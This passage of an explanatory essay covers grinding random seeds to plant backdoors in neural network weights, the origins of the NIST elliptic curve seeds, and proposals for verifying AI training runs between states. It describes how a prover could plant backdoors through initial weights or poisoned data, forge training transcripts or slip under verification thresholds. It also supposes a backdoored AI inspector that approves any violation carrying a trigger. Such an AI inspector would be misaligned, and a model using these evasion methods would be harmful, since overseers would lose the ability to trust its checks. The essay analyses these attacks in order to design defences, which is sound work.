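In the 2026 construction, the key is a vector $z$ of $n$ signs, and every row $a$ of the first layer must satisfy $|\langle a,z\rangle| \le \kappa\sqrt n$. An honest row does so with probability about $2\kappa/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small. The rows are independent, so a layer with $m$ rows passes with probability $(0.8\kappa)^m$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, one row in 125 passes, and finding a ten-row layer that passes takes an average of $125^{10} \approx 10^{21}$ seeds. Varying the key as well as the seed doesn't improve the odds, because each random combination has the same chance of working.

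A large company might be able to try $10^{21}$ seeds. It can drop a seed at the first row that fails, which is usually row one, so with 100 inputs it would generate about $10^{23}$ random numbers. At ten operations per number, that is $10^{24}$ operations, less than the $2.56\times10^{24}$ that Shavit lists for training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022.

But each extra row multiplies the work by 125, and real layers have hundreds of rows. The length of the seed also limits the number of rows, since at $\kappa = 0.01$ there are enough 32-bit seeds for only four rows and enough 64-bit seeds for nine.

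Snoogle's key would also give it little advantage, because an outsider could nearly match it with 100 runs of a fast algorithm. For a matrix of this size, the algorithm "Cool" reached a length of 0.03 in experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues, and a key with $\kappa = 0.01$ would give about 0.02 on the same scale.

| What Snoogle wants | Seeds needed on average |
|---|---|
| A property that one seed in a million has | $10^6$ |
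| A key for ten rows with $\kappa = 0.01$ | $10^{21}$ |
| A key for ten rows with $\kappa = 10^{-9}$, about as strong as the planted ones in the experiments | $10^{91}$ |
| A weak key ($\kappa = 0.24$) for 256 rows | $10^{185}$ |

Snoogle could instead search each honest layer for a good key that it contains by chance. Such keys often exist, but Bogdanov and colleagues assume that finding a strong one is hard. Trying more seeds gives Snoogle more layers to search, but an outsider can spend the same effort searching the one layer that Snoogle delivers.

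Finding a seed that plants the 2022 Fourier backdoor is even harder. Its key $k$ works only if $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a half-integer for every neuron. If Snoogle accepts values within 0.1 of a half-integer, one honestly sampled neuron in five qualifies, and he would have to try about $10^{699}$ seeds to find one where all 1,000 neurons of a network do.

A partial success wouldn't help Snoogle much either. The average of $\cos(2\pi\langle g_i,k\rangle)$ over all neurons is near 0 in an honest network and $-1$ in a perfectly backdoored one. With a million seeds, Snoogle could lower it to about $-0.11$, so adding the key would still mostly scramble the features instead of reversing them.

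Grinding works well for properties that depend on one or two coincidences. If one seed in a million has the property, trying a million seeds gives Snoogle a 63% chance of finding one, and trying three million gives a 95% chance. For example, getting two particular images out of 50,000 into a chosen batch of 64 takes about 620,000 seeds, and Snoogle can check each seed without training a model. Getting ten particular images into that batch would take about $10^{29}$ seeds.

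If a property shows up only after training, each attempt takes a full training run. Suppose 5% of honest training runs would produce a model that approves a certain borderline loan application. Snoogle would need about 20 runs to get such a model. Getting one model that approves ten unrelated applications of this kind would take about $10^{13}$ runs.

Grinding can therefore get favorable treatment for a few borderline cases, but it can't produce the known backdoors in initial weights at realistic sizes. It is more useful for attacks through the data. If a poisoned or subliminal dataset works with one seed in twenty, a trainer who can choose the seed can make it work almost every time. Grinding could also find a new kind of backdoor that occurs naturally in one initialization in a million, though no construction published so far occurs that often.

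### The unexplained seeds of the US elliptic curves

Cryptographers have long argued over seeds of unknown origin. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that now secure much of the web. Each curve comes with a 20-byte seed. Valsorda explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that anyone can hash the seed to derive some of the curve's parameters. This confirms that the curve was generated from the seed, but doesn't show how the seed was chosen. The NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

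If the NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted a weak curve that passed every check. The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG made it reasonable to suspect this kind of sabotage. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats it as a game in which a central authority can submit any curve and supporting data that the public will accept. The paper estimates how much work the sabotage would take but doesn't try to establish whether it happened.

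Nobody had kept a record that could settle the question. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who supposedly generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* shows that NIST told a records requester in 2019 that it had no relevant documents. Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt erodes trust in the infrastructure, even though the curves had no known weakness.

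In October 2026, an internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator in C, started from the computer's clock. The NSA's program took 20 bytes at a time and tested each group until one gave a valid curve. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how Claude used the LLL algorithm to reconstruct the generator's internal state from a few bits of output, then ran the generator backwards to its starting point. A secure generator would not have allowed this. The ten recovered start times all fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on August 16, 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to check the result.

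The discovery constrains the seeds much as Shavit's rule would have, but 29 years later. Before it, as far as anyone knew, the NSA could have tried as many seeds as it was able to and published the best ones. Now each seed has to come from a plausible clock time, and those twelve months contain only about 32 million seconds. This makes a backdoor much less likely but doesn't rule one out, since someone could have tried millions of false clock times to find a one-in-ten-million weakness. Valsorda also reports that the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the program skipped the others. Anthropic's team could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163, or how the NSA chose the base points, a separate set of parameters, for four of the curves.

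## Verifying training runs under agreements between states

With the elliptic curves, other countries had to decide whether to trust numbers that the NSA had supplied. An agreement between states on AI would raise the same problem for entire training runs. Governments might agree, for example, to seek approval before training a model above a certain size, or to keep code for cyberattacks out of the training data. Each would want evidence that its rivals comply, but none would want to show them its own models and data. The main proposals for doing this focus on how much training a country does and what kind. They cover backdoors only briefly, though some of their checks would make backdoors harder to plant.

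### Snapshots and chip inspections

Large training runs need many specialized chips, so Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments monitor the chips. Firmware, the control software built into each chip, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to the prover's own storage. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy would contain only a piece of it. The firmware would also hash the copy and keep the hash where the prover can't alter it. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

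The prover keeps a training transcript for every run. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes stored on them and ask for a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. They also look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Governments would also have to track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody could build a secret stockpile. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023.

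Suppose a secret run needs $H$ operations over $T$ days, and each chip performs $a$ operations a day. The run then occupies at least $H/(aT)$ of the prover's $C$ chips. If each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in a monitoring period of $T_m$ days is $1-e^{-fT_m}$. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence of the run with probability $q = (1-e^{-fT_m})\,H/(aTC)$. To catch the run with probability $p$, inspectors have to check $s$ chips per period, where

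$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

In one row of Shavit's table, training a projected language model with 280 billion weights takes $9.9\times10^{24}$ operations, or a year on 314 NVIDIA H100 chips. If the prover owns 100,000 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence of the run after a month. Inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, to catch the run with 90% probability. A run 13 times larger would require checking only 60 chips a year.

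If $H$ is the legal limit, snapshots from the first $H$ operations can't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Spreading a run over more time and fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. To monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

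These numbers apply to finding an undeclared training run. On average, only two or three of the 771 inspected chips would have taken part in it. That is enough to detect the run, but so few snapshots provide little information about what happened at each step.

### Proof-of-training-transcript

A hash from a chip is useful only if the inspectors can tell whether the matching transcript is genuine. Shavit calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript. A solution consists of rules for recording a run and a procedure for checking the record, and it has to meet three conditions:

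- The procedure accepts genuine transcripts with high probability.
- It finishes within a set amount of computing time.
- A prover who has the genuine transcript needs at least a time $F$ to turn it into a false one that passes with more than an agreed probability.

Verifying training runs under an agreement between states is harder than proof-of-learning. In proof-of-learning, the forger is a thief who has at most the final weights and the unordered training data, and who gains nothing by using more computation than honest training takes. A state that broke an agreement would have the complete true record and could change only the incriminating parts. It might also be willing to use twice the run's computation to hide it, so $F$ has to be far larger than the training time. Nobody has proved even a proof-of-learning scheme secure, and Shavit warned that efficient methods for the harder problem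 might take a long time to develop.

The definition also allows a prover to hide some backdoors. A transcript counts as false only if its data differ from the true data by at least a chosen number of insertions and deletions, or its settings differ by at least a chosen amount. If that number is 1,000, a transcript that omits only 250 poisoned documents doesn't count as false, yet about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments mentioned earlier. A discrepancy that hardly matters for a rule about the total amount of training can therefore be large enough to conceal hidden behavior.

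Advance commitments make forgery harder. When a run starts, the firmware logs a hash of the planned data and settings. The prover doesn't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to them. It could try training in secret first, but on monitored chips the secret run would also leave snapshots, and these would need a transcript too.

The prover also has to commit before it knows which tests the verifier will use. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. It isn't clear how advance commitments could cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist before training starts.

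### Checking a rival's secrets

To check a transcript, the verifier has to re-run parts of the training, but no country would hand its weights and data to a rival. Shavit's answer is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage:

1. The prover gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript.
2. The verifier chooses which stretches of training to check.
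3. The prover loads the actual data and weights into the cluster, which compares them with the hashes.
4. The cluster re-runs the chosen stretches and reports whether they passed.

The cluster can also test whether the run followed the rules, for example by searching a sample of the data for banned material or measuring the final model's abilities. The verifier learns the results but never sees the model.

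The prover must be sure that the cluster leaks nothing, and the verifier must be sure that it computes correctly. This is hard to achieve between countries that can each tamper with chips almost undetectably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and making sure a country submits its real model for testing. They expect most of the technical methods to need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

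They also favor connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer text queries, but it couldn't exchange gradients quickly enough to join a large training run. The verifier wouldn't need to see any code. This is an attractive way to show that no large run took place, but it can't be used to check how an approved run was carried out.

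### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) brings the various methods together, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four tasks: checking that the prover's declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. It describes six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle do all four.

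| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and replacing insecure chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Tapping the fastest links requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements show how much computing took place, and trusted chips re-run samples of it | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
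| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations by their own means | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until there is substantial progress on a long list of open problems. These include building trusted clusters, working out from intercepted traffic what a cluster computed, and detecting code or data designed to fool a re-run. In early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of these problems.

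To verify how a model was trained, Baker and colleagues would re-run random stretches of the training and add further checks to rule out false records. Several of these checks, including memorization tests, come from Choi and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also introduce compute accounting. If the verifier can account for nearly all of the prover's chips, it limits how much computation the prover can use for a forgery. This would remove much of the advantage that makes proof-of-training-transcript so hard. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which combination of checks would be enough.

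### Taps that send only hashes

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a system without any chips that both sides have to trust. It works as follows:

1. Taps on the data center's network links hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what it contains.
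3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover feeds the data behind them into isolated computers on its own site.
4. These computers repeat the original computation and check it against the rules.

The approach uses at least three sets of isolated computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if they all agree. If the verifier's machine were rigged to leak secrets, its output would differ from the others'. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters that copy a signal from one glass fiber into two. Cankaya recommends this approach because researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

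Cankaya also wants the system to capture more detailed evidence than most earlier proposals call for, enough to identify every individual computation. In this view, total training operations and the split between training and answering queries are too coarse to expose covert AI development.

Recording traffic with network taps is easier for a model that answers queries than for one in training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model, and the taps only have to record what enters and leaves the group. In training, far more chips must exchange large amounts of data with each other, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap its much faster internal links. Recording all the traffic on those links isn't practical, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill one terabyte of storage in about ten seconds.

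Tests in 2026 covered individual parts of such a system. The engineering company Amodo Design had begun experiments on verifiably wiping a machine's memory and was studying whether simple optical splitters work at the speeds of AI data centers. Cankaya was still asking people to criticize the overall design on paper before anyone attacked it in a laboratory.

The clearest example of government involvement that Baker and colleagues describe is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the privacy organization OpenMined. It used chip security features to run safety tests on confidential models. This is a useful step towards inspecting a rival's model, but the pilot didn't check how the models were trained.

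### Could such a regime work?

Supporters point out that a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to keep looking compliant. Cankaya and Shavit both assume such an adversary. The verifier then only has to make detection likely enough, and its consequences serious enough, that cheating isn't worth the risk. It doesn't have to block every violation. The START treaties are a precedent. Under them, Russia let the United States make random inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

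Random checks can also take little compute. Cankaya considers cryptographic proofs for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion queries a day with a model of about 13 billion weights. If 100 GPUs produced proofs for a day and no check failed, Cankaya calculates, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. That could still be nearly five million answers. If the same method were applied to a training run of 100,000 steps, about 100 steps could have been tampered with even after 3,000 clean checks.

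Doubts about the hardware are serious. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. A state could also rehearse its attacks on copies of the verifier's equipment and use only those that worked. Cankaya replies that the attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, each time.

False alarms are another danger, because a mismatch may come from a stray cosmic ray or a software error as well as from cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if a verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheating states would use technical excuses to hide violations if the verifier accepted them too easily.

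Progress in AI will also make the rules harder to enforce. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, and better methods for distributed training let a state spread a run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues see the purpose of verification as overseeing the most advanced models, so that countries have time to prepare defenses before others catch up. They don't expect it to hold back a particular ability forever.

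On balance, there is a much stronger case that states could detect each other's large secret training runs than that they could establish exactly how another state trained a declared model. Incriminating evidence on a single chip can expose a secret run, but verifying a declared run depends on proof-of-training-transcript, which remains an unsolved problem.

### Backdoors and seeds in the proposals

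A state has reason to worry about backdoors in a rival's model if it relies on that model, but little reason if only the rival uses it. Baker and colleagues consider agreements under which countries share access to their best models, and warn that malicious data could create backdoors that undermine safety evaluations. For instance, a dangerous ability might not appear in any test until someone supplies the backdoor's key.

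The verification system itself could be backdoored. All three recent proposals consider using AI systems as inspectors, because an AI inspector could read secret data and then have its memory wiped. If one side trained the inspector, the other would be in the same position as the bank that relied on Snoogle to train its loan model. A backdoored inspector could approve any violation that carried the right trigger.

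Shavit mentions protection against backdoors mainly as a side benefit. Cloud companies could use the same security features to show customers that nobody had tampered with their models, and better ways to detect false transcripts might help prove that a model has no backdoor. The short-seed rule would also block a specially designed first layer, though that isn't its purpose.

Baker and colleagues come closest to controlling the random inputs, because their checks on a training record include verifiably random initial weights and data order. But the aim is again to prevent false records. They state that these checks don't need to find dormant backdoors in the prover's code, because it is enough to see whether the code misbehaves on the inputs it received. That is reasonable for checking whether the declared computation took place, but it doesn't protect against a trigger that someone will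 use only later.

To detect poisoned data, they suggest looking for odd statistical patterns, tracing the data's origin and having an AI model read it. They treat these methods as supplements because none is reliable alone. Their report also covers only large-scale violations, so its scope includes a rule about 90% of a model's training data but may not include a rule about all of it. The 250 poisoned documents would easily fit into the remaining 10%.

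Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open research question and asks whether a chance of detection could deter attempts until better methods exist. The draft specifies what a prover must record for an exact re-run, including the chip type, weights, software versions and batch sizes, but doesn't discuss who should choose the seeds of a training run.

Deterrence can't work against the 2022 or 2026 backdoors if the prover controls the first layer. Neither a re-run nor tests of the weights would reliably expose them, so the prover would risk very little however large the penalty. Whistleblowers might not help much either, because one or two engineers could rig a random draw. A large secret run would probably involve many more people, since Google DeepMind lists 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models.

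### What a treaty on backdoors would need

The easiest addition would be a seed that neither side controls. The two states could choose it by the commit-then-reveal method, modified to keep the seed secret from the verifier. The prover commits to its data, its settings and a random string. The verifier then sends another random string, and the prover combines the two to get the seed. The verifier never learns the prover's string, so it can't reconstruct the initial weights, but a trusted cluster can check that the prover combined the strings correctly.

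In one version of Shavit's design, a chip already sends each hash to a server that the verifier trusts and waits for an acknowledgment before continuing. The acknowledgment of the first commitment could carry the verifier's random string.

The cluster would then generate the initial weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, and it would expose a planted first layer with near certainty. As with any partial replay, the cluster should also re-run the last stretch of training and compare the result with the model in use.

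Many runs start from an existing model, so the verifier would need that model's history as well. Baker and colleagues propose that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history. This history would have to go back to the first random weights to rule out a planted initialization. Models trained before the agreement would have no such record, so countries would have to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk.

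Poisoned data would remain the hardest problem. A complete record lets the verifier search the data that the prover actually used, but finding poisoned data would require a much more sensitive search than finding large amounts of banned material. Cankaya's idea of keeping evidence for later examination would help, because a prover who planted a backdoor would have to fool both the tests available at the time and any that researchers invented while the records still existed. This would require storing, for years after the run, entire datasets and many checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.
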